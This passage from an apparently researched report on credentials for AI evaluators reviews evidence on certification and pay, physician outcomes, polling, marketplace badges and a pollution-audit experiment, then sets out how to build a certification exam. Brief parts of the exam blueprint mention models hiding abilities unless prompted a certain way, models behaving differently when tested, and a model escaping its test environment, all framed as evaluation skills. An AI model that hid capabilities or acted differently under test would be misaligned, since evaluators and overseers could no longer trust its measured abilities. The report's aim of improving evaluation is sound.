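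Baird, Bozick and Zaber (2021), in *Beyond Traditional Academic Degrees*, used the 2015 and 2016 surveys to study certification on its own. Of their roughly 443,000 records, about 11,000 belonged to people with a certification and no licence. A conventional comparison within occupations and industries gave a pay premium of 6.3% for people with at least a bachelor's degree and 9% for people with less education. These figures are close to the earlier 7.5%, even though the two surveys define certification differently.

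Baird and colleagues then tried to account for ambition and other traits that a survey can't record. They needed a factor that makes a person more likely to get certified but has no other effect on that person's pay. They used the share of certified people among those of the same sex, race and education in the same local area, on the theory that people copy their peers. If pay is higher where peers are more often certified, and nothing else about those places explains it, the certificate is the likely cause.

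| | Workers compared | Gap before allowing for occupation | Gap within occupations | Gap within occupations after modelling selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gittleman and colleagues | All education levels, 2012 | 10.0% | 7.5% | Not attempted |
| Baird and colleagues | Bachelor's degree or more, 2015–16 | 9.9% | 6.3% | 4.9%, not statistically significant |
| Baird and colleagues | Less than a bachelor's degree, 2015–16 | 13.8% | 9.0% | 9.5%, not statistically significant |

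(Both studies measure gaps in logarithms, which are close to percentages when the gap is small.)

The 4.9% in the last column is almost useless as evidence, because its margin of error runs from a pay cut of more than a quarter to a rise of about half. Some other estimates from the same method are not believable. One implies that certification multiplies the pay of workers without a degree by nearly six, and another that it cuts certified graduates' pay by about two-thirds. Places with many certified people probably differ in ways that affect pay directly, such as having more technology companies. Baird and colleagues attribute the imprecision partly to the varying quality of certifications, which would make any average hard to estimate.

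Relevance to the job seems to matter too. *Market Value of Non Degree Credentials* (2025) analysed 37.7 million American résumés and covered a wider range of credentials. A worker's first job-relevant credential was associated with 3.8% higher pay, and each further relevant one with another 1%. An irrelevant first credential was also associated with higher pay, but the premium was less than half as large as for a relevant one. An irrelevant credential is unlikely to make anyone better at the job, so this smaller premium may roughly measure selection. If so, the value of a relevant credential would be closer to 2% than 4%. Workers who had not been to college gained nearly twice as much as graduates, which is discouraging for AI evaluation, where most people presumably have degrees.

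A graduate earning $120,000 a year would gain about $7,600 a year from a 6.3% premium, and would recover the $25,000 cost from the earlier worked example in a little over three years. With a 2% premium, that would take more than ten years. The studies don't show which figure is closer to the truth. Neither figure shows that certified people do better work, since a defence contractor might pay more for a CISSP holder only because it needs one to win a contract.

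### Patient outcomes

Medicine has the best evidence on quality of work because hospitals and insurers record what happens to patients. The studies make three different comparisons, which people often confuse.

*Specialty Board Certification and Clinical Outcomes* (Lisa Sharp and colleagues, 2002) reviewed studies published between 1966 and 1999 that compared certified doctors with uncertified ones. Only 13 papers met the reviewers' standards. They contained 33 separate findings, of which 16 favoured certified doctors, 14 showed no difference and 3 favoured uncertified doctors. The studies measured outcomes too different to combine into one estimate. Counting findings gives small and large studies equal weight, and journals are more likely to publish positive results, so 16 out of 33 is modest support for certification.

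A later, much larger comparison was more consistent with a small benefit. Rachel Reid and colleagues, in *Associations Between Physician Characteristics and Quality of Care* (2010), used insurance claims to check how often about 10,000 Massachusetts doctors gave recommended care. The average was 62.5%, and certified doctors scored 3.3 percentage points higher than uncertified ones. Claims show whether doctors ordered a recommended test, but not whether they diagnosed a difficult case correctly.

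Even a reliable difference between certified and uncertified doctors would not show that the examination caused it. Certified doctors have also completed specialty training, and the uncertified group includes doctors who failed, never applied or trained elsewhere. AI evaluators have no common training, so any benefit from certifying them would have to come from the examination itself or from studying for it.

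#### Doctors who had to recertify

Two studies published together in the medical journal JAMA in 2014 compared certified doctors who had to recertify with certified doctors who did not. The internal medicine board had put a time limit only on certificates issued from 1990 onwards, so whether a doctor had to recertify depended mostly on when that doctor had finished training. Ambition can hardly have influenced that timing, which makes selection a much smaller problem here than in the other comparisons.

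Bradley Gray and colleagues compared patients of 956 internists certified in 1991, who had to recertify, with patients of 974 certified in 1989, who did not. They counted hospital admissions that good care outside hospital might have prevented. These admissions rose in both groups as the patients aged, from about 37 or 38 a year per 1,000 patients to about 61 or 62, and the requirement made no detectable difference. Annual costs per patient grew by $167 less in the group whose doctors had to recertify, a difference of about 2.5% of the average cost.

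In the other study, John Hayes and colleagues compared doctors with lifetime certificates to doctors with time-limited ones, among 105 internists at four veterans' hospitals. They found no significant difference on ten measures of care, such as control of blood pressure. With so few doctors, the study could easily have missed a small effect.

Critics of recertification can fairly cite both results, but the results are evidence about only one renewal scheme. Every doctor in both studies had earned the original certificate, so the results don't show that it was worthless. They also leave open whether renewal would help in a field where knowledge goes out of date faster than in general medicine.

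#### Examination scores

The third kind of study compares candidates who scored well with those who scored badly. In 2008, Eric Holmboe and colleagues studied about 3,600 general internists who had taken the recertification examination. Those who scored in the top quarter were somewhat more likely than those in the bottom quarter to give recommended diabetes care and breast screening, but no more likely to test heart patients' cholesterol.

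*Associations of Internal Medicine Residency Milestone Ratings and Certification Examination Scores With Patient Outcomes* (Gray and colleagues, JAMA, 2024) covers 6,898 newly trained hospitalists, doctors who treat general medical patients in hospital, and about 455,000 hospital stays by Medicare patients from 2017 to 2019. Patients whose doctor had scored in the top quarter on the initial certification examination were 8% less likely to die within seven days, and 9.3% less likely to return to hospital within seven days of leaving, than patients whose doctor had scored in the bottom quarter. About 3.5% of all the patients died within a week, so the difference is roughly three deaths per 1,000 admissions.

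Supervisors had also rated the same doctors at the end of training, but high ratings were not associated with better outcomes. This finding is especially relevant to a new credential because the written examination results reflected something about performance that experienced colleagues missed, even though they had watched the candidates work. Supervisors may have been reluctant to give low marks to people they knew. An endorsement from a colleague, such as the CISSP requires, could have the same weakness.

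Several of the researchers, including Gray, worked for the internal medicine board, which sells the examination. Hospital patients seldom choose their hospitalist, so healthier patients are less likely to have gone to better doctors, but high scorers may still have found jobs at hospitals with better nurses and equipment. A certificate separates doctors who passed from those who failed, but the study compared the highest scorers with the lowest. It therefore does not show that the pass mark is in the right place, or that a doctor who just passed is better than one who just failed.

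### Surveys by organisations that grant credentials

The main evidence of public demand for credentials in AI comes from BCS, which itself awards a credential, Chartered IT Professional status. BCS commissioned the polling company YouGov to survey 2,202 UK adults online on 6 and 7 August 2025, and YouGov weighted the results to represent the adult population. BCS's *Trustworthy Technology* (2025) reports that 82% agreed that anyone whose AI job greatly affects people's lives should be "required" to have chartered or registered status. For IT professionals whose systems affect the public, 85% wanted a compulsory register and an independent code of conduct, "like doctors or lawyers".

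With a sample this large, chance could shift these percentages by only about two points. The meaning of the answers is less certain. People readily agree that someone with power over their lives should have to meet a standard, but the results don't show how many would still agree if registration made services slower or more expensive. Most respondents probably had no particular AI job in mind. Support for a compulsory rule is also weak evidence that a voluntary credential would spread, because the respondents are not the people who hire evaluators.

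Opinion was much more divided on who should be responsible for standards. Respondents could choose more than one option. Half chose an independent professional body such as BCS, 46% the government, 42% employers, 41% a dedicated regulator and only 34% industry-wide certification boards. In answer to another question, 75% said they would trust an IT professional more if they were on a register and bound by a code, though only 21% would trust them "a lot more".

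BCS concluded that registration should be an essential condition for all public sector technology roles and recommended its own register, which would bring it members and fees if the government agreed. This interest doesn't make the polling false, but it is a good reason to wait for a survey that someone else has commissioned. The wording is also softer in BCS's online summary, where the 82% believed that people in such roles "should be professionally registered", without the word "required". The Engineering Council's *AI professionals should be professionally registered reveals new BCS report* (2025) repeats the softer version. The Engineering Council, which oversees the registration of British engineers, was reporting the same poll, so its article is not independent evidence.

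#### Salary surveys and the gap in the evidence on AI

Certification bodies such as ISC2 and the IAPP also survey pay in their fields and typically report that certified practitioners earn more. They tend to recruit respondents through membership and mailing lists, so they miss many practitioners who have no interest in the credential. People who like their careers may be more willing to answer. The comparison group often includes newcomers still studying for the exam.

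Differences in experience alone can produce a large pay gap between certificate holders and non-holders. Suppose that holders have worked for ten years on average and non-holders for five, and that each year of experience adds 3% to pay. Holders will then earn about 16% more even if the certificate itself has no effect on pay. The CISSP normally requires five years' experience, so a simple pay comparison between its holders and everyone else in security partly reflects experience.

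As of November 2026, no independent study appears to have measured what holders of AI credentials earn, whether employers prefer them or whether they do better work. The available figures come from organisations that sell the credentials or preparation courses.

The large national surveys can't fill the gap yet. The American studies of certification and pay used data from before the current AI credentials existed. The samples are also too small, since a survey of 25,600 people includes roughly one in every 6,000 American workers. Even if the country had 6,000 AI evaluators, the survey would probably include only about one.

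### When a correlation is enough

A hospital that needs an evaluator doesn't have to know why certified people do better work. In the worked example of uptake, the examination taught nobody anything, but holders were still more likely to be competent than non-holders. A correlation would be enough for the hospital if the credential added to what it could already learn from a candidate's employer, references and past reports. Most of the medical studies don't test that condition. The 2024 study comes closest, because it compared examination scores with supervisors' ratings.

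A person deciding whether to take the exam needs to know whether certification itself raises pay. If certified people earn more only because they were already more capable, getting certified won't raise a candidate's pay. Comparisons within an occupation narrow the range of plausible effects, but they can't rule out an effect of zero. Randomised experiments, in which chance decides who gets or displays a credential, are better suited to this question.

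A government deciding whether to require the credential faces a harder problem, because a requirement would change who holds it. Volunteers may be unusually keen, so their results might not carry over to people who have to sit the examination. The 2014 studies are the most relevant here because they examined a requirement. They found little or no effect on the quality of care.

All of these comparisons also require a record of whether the work was good. Medicare records deaths and readmissions, which researchers can match to individual doctors. No comparable record links AI evaluators to the later behaviour of the models they tested. Without one, researchers cannot calculate even a correlation between certification and good work in this field.

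## What experiments show about certificates and auditors

Randomised experiments avoid the selection bias in pay surveys because chance determines who displays a certificate or works under a new rule. A natural experiment relies on an outside event, such as a website's change of policy, that separates similar people in much the same way. The studies described here cover course certificates, freelance work, home repairs, online shops and pollution audits, but none tested a credential for AI evaluators.

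### Showing a certificate to employers

The largest experiment took place on Coursera, an online course website. Athey and Palikot (2024), in *The Value of Non-Traditional Credentials in the Labor Market*, studied about 880,000 people who had earned certificates in business or computing subjects between September 2022 and March 2023. All came from developing countries or had no college degree. A random half was assigned to get up to two messages urging them to add the certificate to their LinkedIn profile, with a button that did it in two clicks. The other half got no message and had to copy a link by hand to add theirs. Both groups had already earned their certificates, so the experiment measured the effect of showing a certificate separately from that of taking the course.

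Athey and Palikot tracked the careers of about 37,000 learners who had given Coursera their LinkedIn address. Eight to twelve months later, learners in the group offered the messages were 2.8 percentage points more likely to display the certificate, a relative increase of 17%. (The figure in the abstract is 17 percentage points, which contradicts the paper's results.) In the other group, 17.3% reported a new job, and the share was 1 percentage point higher in the group offered the messages. The plausible range for that difference is from almost zero to nearly 2 points.

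For every 1,000 learners offered the messages, about 28 more displayed a certificate and about 10 more reported a new job. If the certificates account for all ten jobs, they led to a new job for about one in three of the people persuaded to display one. Athey and Palikot's own estimate, from a different statistical model, is about one in four, with a margin of error from zero to one in two. Even one in four is hard to believe for a short online course. The messages may also have prompted some learners to start looking for work, since they asked whether learners wanted to boost their careers. The extra jobs do not seem to be merely the result of people updating their profiles, since profiles in the two groups were about the same length and the effect was similar for jobs that began at least four months later.

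The effect was 1.3 points among the learners with the poorest job prospects, and too small to detect among those with the best. This fits the idea that a certificate helps most when employers have little else to go on, although having poor prospects is not the same as employers lacking information. A direct comparison of the two groups found no statistically significant difference, but another test in the paper found a clear one. AI evaluators probably have better job prospects than most of these learners, so they may be more like those who gained little. The 7,355 courses in the experiment included *Neural Networks and Deep Learning*, but the main results pool all the courses.

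Freelancers on online labour platforms can take skill tests and show the resulting badges on their profiles. In *Do digital skill certificates help new workers enter the market* (2019), Otto Kässi and Vili Lehdonvirta found that these certificates raised workers' earnings. Most of the gain came from projects that paid more, by up to 10%, while the number of projects hardly changed. They attribute the gain to employers being less uncertain about the workers, rather than to workers becoming more productive. Workers chose whether to take the tests, so this is weaker evidence than a randomised experiment.

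Workers who completed more certificates tended to be in a worse position in the labour market. In Spence's signalling model, by contrast, the most productive workers acquire the signal. Certificates also benefited people with some work experience more than complete newcomers, and Kässi and Lehdonvirta suggest that stricter tests would help newcomers more. An easy test may reassure an employer who already has some reason to trust a worker, but do little for a worker with no record.

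Newcomers can get a work record only if someone hires them first. In *Inefficient Hiring in Entry-Level Labor Markets*, Pallais (2014) invited data-entry workers on the platform oDesk to apply for ten-hour jobs. From the 3,767 who asked for $3 an hour or less, she hired 952 at random and gave each a public evaluation, which was detailed for some and brief for others. Being hired substantially improved workers' later employment, and a detailed evaluation improved it further.

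Pallais argues that employers hire too few inexperienced workers because an employer who tries one out pays for information that mostly benefits the worker. AI evaluation may have the same problem, since an organisation that gives a newcomer a first project bears the risk of a poor report. A foundation or government could pay for trial projects and publish an assessment of each one. But even an expert may struggle to judge an AI evaluation, whereas an employer can check data entry against the original documents.

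### Licences and customer reviews

Clients may also ignore a credential when they have information they prefer. *Consumer Protection in an Online World* (Farronato, Fradkin and colleagues, 2024) examines a large American website where people hire plumbers, electricians and other tradespeople. The data covered more than a million requests for work in 2015, according to JLC's *Research: Licensing Status Not Important to Consumers*, an article in the building trade press. The website verified licences and displayed them on tradespeople's profiles. Farronato and colleagues used differences in when a licence appeared to separate its effect on customers' choices from that of the tradesperson's other qualities.

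Customers responded more to reviews than to a verified licence. A separate consumer survey gave the same result, and some evidence suggested that people treat reviews and licences as substitutes. In states with stricter licensing rules, prices were higher but customers were no more satisfied. This is only a correlation, because the states may differ in other ways.

Licences may still carry information despite these results. A homeowner can see whether the electrician turned up on time, but not whether the wiring behind the wall is safe, so good reviews may reveal little about safety. Some customers may also have assumed that everyone on the website had a licence. AI evaluators have few public reviews, so their clients might pay more attention to a credential.

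### When a quality badge is worth most

*Market Structure, Reputation, and the Value of Quality Certification* (Elfenbein, Fisman and McManus, 2014) compared the value of eBay's "top rated seller" badge across thousands of markets. eBay judges all sellers by the same criteria and puts the badge on the listings of those who qualify. Sellers gain and lose the badge abruptly, and many list the same item at the same price before and after. The study used 1.6 million groups of such listings from nearly 23,000 sellers on eBay's British site. Comparing the same seller's listings with and without the badge largely removes the selection bias that affects studies of pay.

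The badge raised the chance of a sale by 7%, after allowing for the better position that badged items get in search results. For an item at the median price of £14, a buyer would pay about 89p more to buy from a badged seller. The average conceals large differences between markets and sellers:

| Condition | How the badge's effect differed |
|---|---|
| Few other badged listings in the product category | About 50% larger than where badges were common |
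| Many competing sellers | Almost twice as large as where a few sellers dominated |
| Low feedback score, and so a short record of past sales | 45% larger than for sellers with a high score |

(Each row compares the 25th percentile with the 75th.)

The last row is the best evidence that a credential and a reputation can substitute for each other. It appears to conflict with Kässi and Lehdonvirta's finding that experienced freelancers gained more than newcomers. But eBay awards the badge based on past sales, so even the sellers with low scores had some record. Together, the two studies suggest that a credential may be worth most to people who have done some work but are not yet well known. Among AI evaluators, that might be someone with two or three years' experience at a little-known firm.

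Rarity alone would not make a credential for AI evaluators valuable, since a new voluntary credential is rare mainly because few people have applied. The eBay badges in the first row are rare for a different reason. eBay assesses every seller, so a seller without a badge has failed to qualify. Elfenbein and colleagues argue that badges are rare in categories where many sellers are unreliable, which is where buyers most need them. The first row therefore need not contradict the worked example of uptake, in which a credential became more valuable as more people held it.

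Having more sellers with badges also reduced other sellers' sales, especially for those who already had a badge. Early holders of a credential might therefore lose income as more people earn it, which fits the theory of closure.

The British buyers were choosing inexpensive goods and could complain if a parcel arrived broken. Clients of AI evaluators spend far more and may never discover a mistake. The study shows how buyers use a mark of quality, but it doesn't show that clients will trust one that nobody can check against results.

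### What happened when eBay raised the standard

In 2009 eBay replaced a badge based largely on sales volume with the stricter "top rated seller" badge. Hui, Saeedi and colleagues used the change as a natural experiment in *Raising the Bar* (2023), with data from hundreds of product categories on the American site. To earn the new badge, sellers also had to keep buyers' complaints below a set limit, according to the American Economic Association's summary of the research, *Market design and third-party certificates* (2023). The stricter standard attracted more new sellers of very high quality, but also more of very low quality and fewer of middling quality.

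A small example shows why. Suppose that five sellers have qualities of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, and that buyers see only the badge and pay for average quality. If sellers need a quality of at least 2 to get a badge, those with badges average 3.5 and the only seller without one is worth 1. If the standard rises to 4, the average rises to 4.5 among sellers with badges and to 2 among the others, though no seller has improved. The two best sellers gain, and so does the worst, because buyers can no longer tell it apart from the sellers with qualities of 2 and 3. Those two sellers lose, since buyers used to pay them 3.5 and now pay 2.

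A very hard examination for AI evaluators could have the same effect. Competent but unexceptional evaluators would fail it, and buyers could then struggle to tell them from incompetent ones. Hui told the association that a marketplace that mainly wants to remove its worst sellers, such as a ride-sharing service, might do better to lower its standard. A hospital that checks a chatbot for internal use mostly needs to avoid incompetent evaluators, so a moderate standard suits it better. A government that wants to know whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon needs the best evaluators it can find, so it may want a harder examination. On eBay, consumers gained mainly in markets with more complaints, where quality presumably matters more to them.

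The new badge also came with lower fees and higher positions in search results, so the stricter standard was not the only change. Sellers can also enter a market on eBay in an afternoon, and few people could become AI evaluators that quickly.

### Certified auditors who misreported pollution

These studies look at how buyers and employers react to a credential. An experiment in Gujarat, India, instead examined what certified people do after a client hires them. Since 1996, the most polluting factories there have had to submit a yearly environmental audit. The factory chooses and pays the auditor, who visits three times to measure pollution in its waste water and smoke, then sends a report to the state's pollution regulator.

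Gujarat had strict rules about who could audit factories. The regulator had to recertify audit teams every two years. Each team needed four people with degrees in environmental engineering, chemical engineering, chemistry and biology, at least two of them with a year's experience in environmental management. A team could audit no more than 15 factories a year, and an audit firm could not keep the same client for more than three years in a row. Auditors who filed false reports could lose their certification. Even so, factories paid about 24,000 rupees (just under $500) for an audit, well below the estimated cost of taking all the measurements, which suggests that some auditors were not taking them.

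Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to test different rules. They took 473 factories around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat and placed about half in a treatment group at random, for the audits of 2009 and 2010. The other factories kept the old system. The treatment had four parts:

1. The researchers assigned an auditor to each factory at random, and the factory had to accept that auditor.
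2. A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the cost of a proper audit.
3. Staff from independent engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings, typically about ten days later. Duflo and colleagues call these visits backchecks.
4. In the second year, the fee depended on how closely the auditor's readings matched the backchecks. The most accurate half of auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter received 35,000.

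Near the end of the second year, the same colleges also rechecked a sample of factories under the old system. In the most striking result, auditors had reported 7% of these factories as over the legal limit for suspended particles, an air pollutant, but the colleges found 59% over it. Auditors tended to invent readings just inside the limit, where they would not attract attention.

| Share of particle readings between 75% and 100% of the legal limit | Auditors' reports | Backchecks |
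|---|---|---|
| Old system | 73% | 19% |
| New system | 39% | 14% |

Under the old system, the share of all pollutant readings within the limit was 29 percentage points higher in auditors' reports than in the backchecks. The new system cut this gap by about 80%, though some false reporting continued.

About six months after the last audits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower among factories in the treatment group (a standard deviation measures how widely readings typically vary). The dirtiest factories accounted for the reduction, probably because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties for them. The share of readings within the legal limit did not rise detectably. Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimated the benefits at $7,300 per factory and the costs at $1,300.

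Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, including 15 in the second year. The same firm's readings were 18 percentage points less likely to be within the limit at factories under the new system than at those under the old one. Better auditors joining the new system therefore can't explain the result. These firms knew how to measure pollution, but whether they reported it truthfully depended on who chose them, who paid them and whether anyone checked.

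The experiment cannot show which of the four parts mattered most, because the treated factories got them all together. Reported pollution jumped when accuracy pay began in the second year, which suggests the pay had an effect of its own, but that comparison was not randomised. The two years were also too short to show whether auditors and the people checking them would eventually collude. Gujarat's regulator adopted random assignment of auditors in new guidelines in 2015, according to *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* by J-PAL, a research network to which the four researchers belong.

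### Applying the Gujarat rules to AI evaluation

Certification was still useful in Gujarat, because a regulator can assign auditors at random only if it already knows who is competent, and the researchers recruited only from the certified list. A credential for AI evaluators could provide a similar list. It could also give evaluators something to lose, if the certification body can find out when a report is false.

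Checking an AI evaluator's report would be harder than checking a pollution audit in Gujarat. A second team can measure the same chimney with the same equipment, but two honest evaluators may get different results from the same model because one is better at eliciting its capabilities. The developer may also have updated the model between the two tests. A backcheck would therefore need access to the same version of the model, and it would be most reliable on plain facts, such as whether the evaluator ran the tests described in the report. Randomly assigning evaluators would also be difficult, because only a handful of organisations may be able to test a frontier model for a particular danger, whereas Gujarat had around 40 audit firms for a standard task. Paying evaluators from a common fund would be easier to copy, and several proposals for the AI sector include it.

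The Gujarat experiment also didn't compare certified auditors with uncertified ones, so it doesn't show how much certification adds to skill. Researchers could test this for AI evaluators by planting a known flaw in a model and comparing how often certified and uncertified evaluators find it. But the field is small, so it would be hard to recruit enough evaluators to detect a difference reliably. If certified evaluators found the flaw 80% of the time and uncertified ones 50% of the time, an experiment with 20 people in each group would miss the difference about half the time. Even a detected difference would not show that certification made the evaluators better, unless researchers had randomly chosen who could prepare for the examination.

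## How an examination for AI evaluators can be built

A new credential for AI evaluators would have no track record, so at first clients could judge it only by its examination and the reputation of the people who built it. Accreditation bodies check examinations against ISO/IEC 17024, the international standard for bodies that certify people. The standard also applies to welders and food inspectors, so it sets out a procedure for deciding what an AI evaluator should know but does not specify the content. Following this procedure also lets a certification body explain to a failed candidate why it asked a question and how it chose the pass mark.

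### The 2026 edition of ISO/IEC 17024

The third edition of the standard, ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2026), replaced the 2012 edition in March 2026. The main changes it lists are revised definitions, text shared with related standards, and requirements for certification bodies that use AI. It defines competence as the ability to apply knowledge and skills to achieve intended results, so knowing facts about a job is not enough.

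Certification bodies that already have accreditation get time to adjust. A transition policy from IAS (2026), an American accreditation body, refers to a 36-month period. Melconian (2026), in *ISO/IEC 17024:2026*, gives 31 March 2029 as the final deadline at ANAB, another American accreditor. Melconian, whose company sells AI services to certification bodies, also warns that nobody can produce a year of monitoring records the week before an assessment. A new AI credential would therefore probably have to run for a while before gaining accreditation.

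### From the job to the questions

An examination starts with a job task analysis, a structured study of what practitioners do. Researchers can interview practitioners, hold group discussions, run a survey or watch people at work, according to ISO's *How to develop schemes for the certification of persons* (2016), a guide to the previous edition. They list the tasks, then the knowledge and skills each task needs. The analysis also determines the entry requirements for applicants. ISO's example of a bad requirement is an engineering degree for bricklayers, and a doctorate requirement for AI evaluators would likewise have to be relevant to their work.

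A wider group then reports in a survey how often they do each task and how much it matters. In a small field, the results can easily mislead. For example, if two organisations employ most of the respondents, the examination will reflect how those two work. In guidance on job analysis, the US Department of Defense (DoD) asks for a report that includes the survey, the response rate, how the researchers chose the recipients, and how well the respondents represent them.

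The content blueprint uses these findings to set each task's share of the marks. A simple method is to multiply the average ratings for importance and frequency. Suppose evaluators rate prompt writing 3 out of 5 for importance and 5 for frequency. They rate stopping a model that has escaped its test environment 5 for importance and 1 for frequency. Prompt writing would then get three times as many marks, although a mistake in stopping the model could do far more damage. The experts who approve the blueprint should correct results like this and record their reasons.

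Each question should test a task on the blueprint. For example, a question could describe an evaluator who tries 30 prompts on the same 50 tasks and reports the score of the best prompt, then ask what is wrong with the result. The evaluator has used the same tasks to choose the prompt and to measure the model, which inflates the score. If all 30 prompts were equally good, the model's true success rate was 50%, and luck affected each prompt independently, the best prompt would still score about 64% by luck. The wrong options should be mistakes that candidates actually make, such as thinking that 30 prompts were too few. A second expert then checks that only one answer is right.

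The certification body should pilot each question on people similar to the future candidates before counting it towards anyone's result. A question's difficulty is the share of people who answer it correctly, and its discrimination is the difference in that share between strong and weak candidates. If 85% of the top third and 40% of the bottom third get a question right, it separates them well. If weak candidates do better than strong ones, the official answer may be wrong. The field of AI evaluation may be too small for precise pilots. When 60% of 40 people answer a question correctly, the true figure could be from about 45% to 75%.

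Established certification bodies often neglect this work. In a technical note, IAS (2026) ranks the faults it finds when assessing these bodies and lists examinations first. Many bodies do not calculate the difficulty or discrimination of their questions, and some cannot trace the questions back to the job analysis.

### The pass mark and the Angoff method

A fixed cut score, or pass mark, of 70% would be lenient on an easy paper and harsh on a hard one. The Angoff method, named after the American psychologist William Angoff, instead bases the cut score on how hard the questions are. Judges who know the work imagine a barely competent candidate, someone just good enough to do the job. For each question, they estimate the probability that this person would answer correctly.

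Suppose an examination has four questions and the judges' estimates are 0.9, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.4. Their sum, 2.6, is the score a barely competent candidate would get on average, so the cut score is 2.6 out of 4, or 65%. Scores are whole numbers, so a candidate would need 3 to pass. On an examination of 100 questions with the same average estimate, the pass mark would be 65.

The result depends on the judges. If ten judges' totals for a 100-question paper typically differ from the average by six marks, another panel of ten could easily set a pass mark two marks higher or lower. Experts may also forget how hard they once found the work and expect too much. Pilot results help correct this. If the judges gave 0.9 to a question that only half of the pilot group answered correctly, they should look at it again.

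In AI evaluation, judges may disagree about who the barely competent candidate is. One from a frontier developer might picture someone who can test an unreleased model without help, while one from a hospital might picture someone who can check a supplier's claims about a chatbot. The average of their estimates would suit neither job. The certification body therefore has to decide exactly what work the credential covers before the judges meet.

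### How far chance affects the result

ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2025), a draft of the new edition, defines reliability as the consistency of scores across times, places, versions of the examination and examiners. Statisticians express it as a number from 0 to 1. The typical error in one person's score is the standard deviation of all the scores multiplied by the square root of (1 − reliability). With a standard deviation of 10 marks and a reliability of 0.84, the typical error is 4 marks. If the pass mark is 65, a candidate whose true level is 69 will fail about one time in six.

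Practical tests usually have fewer tasks than written papers have questions, so luck affects the scores more. If a test of four tasks has a reliability of 0.5, it would need 16 similar tasks to reach 0.8, by a standard formula. If four tasks fill a day, the longer test would take four days.

Examiners add another source of error. If two examiners each pass 70% of candidates and agree on 70 out of 100 cases, they agree on only 12 more cases than would be expected if they had each passed 70% at random (58). Detailed marking guides and practice on sample work can improve agreement, and the certification body should keep measuring it once the examination is in use.

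### An illustrative blueprint for AI evaluators

The blueprint below is an illustration, and its percentages are invented. Much of its content comes from *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, guidance for outside evaluators from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The Network is a group of government institutes with ten members, including the UK, the US and the European Union. A real blueprint would need a job task analysis, because guidance on what evaluators should do may miss much of what they actually do.

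| Skill and share of marks | Multiple choice | Supervised practical test | Review of past work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threat modelling, 10% | Tests knowledge of common routes to harm | Candidate works out how an unfamiliar system could cause harm | Good evidence if the candidate wrote the plan |
| Test design, 20% | Tests whether candidates can spot a flawed test | Candidate chooses tests within a fixed budget and defends the choice | Best for designs that take weeks |
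| Capability elicitation, 20% | Tests the rules but not the skill | Best, if examiners know what the model can do | Hard to judge, since the model's true ability is usually unknown |
| Statistics, 15% | Good for interpreting results | Good for analysing untidy data | A colleague may have done the analysis |
| Secure handling of models, 10% | Tests knowledge of procedures | Best: candidate sets up an isolated test environment | Records are often confidential |
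| Judging whether a model behaves differently under test, 10% | Tests what a lack of visible signs does and doesn't prove | Candidate searches transcripts that contain planted signs | Shows how cautiously the candidate has drawn conclusions |
| Reporting limits, 10% | Weak | Good: candidate writes up a supplied set of results | Good, if the text is the candidate's own |
| Conflicts of interest, 5% | Tests whether candidates recognise a conflict | Candidate drafts a disclosure for an invented case | Best, if examiners can check past disclosures |

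In threat modelling, the evaluator works out who might cause harm with a system, how, and which of the system's abilities would matter. In test design, the evaluator finds a way to measure those abilities. A candidate should notice if a test is saturated, meaning the strongest models all score too highly to be distinguished, or if its questions may have been in the training data. A practical task could also have a tight deadline. France's evaluation institute advises evaluators who lack time or computing power to start from the decision their work will inform, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

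The practical test has the greatest advantage in assessing capability elicitation. An examiner could train a model to hide an ability unless the user approaches the model in a certain way, then ask candidates to find out whether the model has that ability. Unlike a client, the examiner would know the right answer. Candidates should also use separate tasks for adjusting prompts and for the final score. The International Network suggests a few tasks for exploration, 70–80% for adjustments and 20–30% for the final measurement, though these proportions are only a starting point.

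A statistics question could ask about a model that solves a task in 20% of attempts. If a report counts the task as solved when any of five attempts succeeds, the success rate rises to 67%. Both figures are correct, but a report that gives only the higher one could mislead a client who wants to know how often the model works the first time. Candidates could also explain what it means when a model fails all 20 of 20 attempts. Its true success rate could still be as high as 14%, which is a serious risk if an attacker can try hundreds of times.

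The examination can require less of candidates on the subject of models that behave differently when tested. A model sometimes writes that it seems to be in an evaluation, and the evaluator should report this. But a model may recognise a test without writing anything about it, and the Network describes measuring such awareness as an open line of research. Examiners therefore can't yet expect candidates to measure it reliably, though they can fairly mark down anyone who claims to have ruled it out.

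A total score lets candidates make up for weakness in one skill with strength in another. That is reasonable for threat modelling and statistics, but a high statistics mark should not make up for connecting a dangerous model to the internet. ASTM (2018), an American standard for practical examinations, uses the term "gating item" for something a candidate must pass to pass the whole test. Secure handling and the disclosure of conflicts are the most suitable gating items. There should be few of them, because even careful people make mistakes. If a competent candidate has a 5% chance of failing each item, about 10% of competent candidates would fail a test with two gating items, and about a third would fail one with eight.

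### Combining the formats

Multiple-choice examinations are cheap, cover many topics and produce the same score whoever marks them. Evidence from hospital doctors also supports written examinations, since doctors' scores were related to their patients' survival and supervisors' ratings were not. But medicine has far more settled knowledge to test than AI evaluation does.

Reviews of past work show what a candidate can do over months, under normal conditions. But they favour people whose employers publish reports. A junior evaluator may have contributed only one chart to an excellent report, and a senior one may be unable to show anything because of confidential contracts. Examiners come from the same small field, so they might recognise a report's author even without the name.

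An examination could sensibly combine a written paper on knowledge and statistics, a practical test of elicitation and secure handling, and an interview about one piece of past work. Candidates whose work is confidential could discuss an invented case instead. The practical test would take the most examiner time. If 200 candidates each needed two examiners for a day, the certification body would have to find 400 days of expert time in a field where experts are scarce. It could reduce that number by admitting only candidates who had passed the written paper.

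### A blueprint for AI safety managers

An AI safety manager needs to understand evaluations but rarely runs them. The manager's blueprint should therefore put more weight on decisions, records and dealing with colleagues. The shares in this example are also invented.

| Part of the job | Share of marks | Most suitable format |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks and keeping a risk register | 20% | Case study |
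| Setting conditions for a release | 20% | Case study with an interview |
| Reading evaluators' reports | 15% | Written questions about a real or invented report |
| Monitoring and responding to incidents | 20% | Timed simulation |
| Laws and standards | 10% | Multiple choice, revised often |
| Authority, escalation and pressure from colleagues | 15% | Role play and questions about past decisions |

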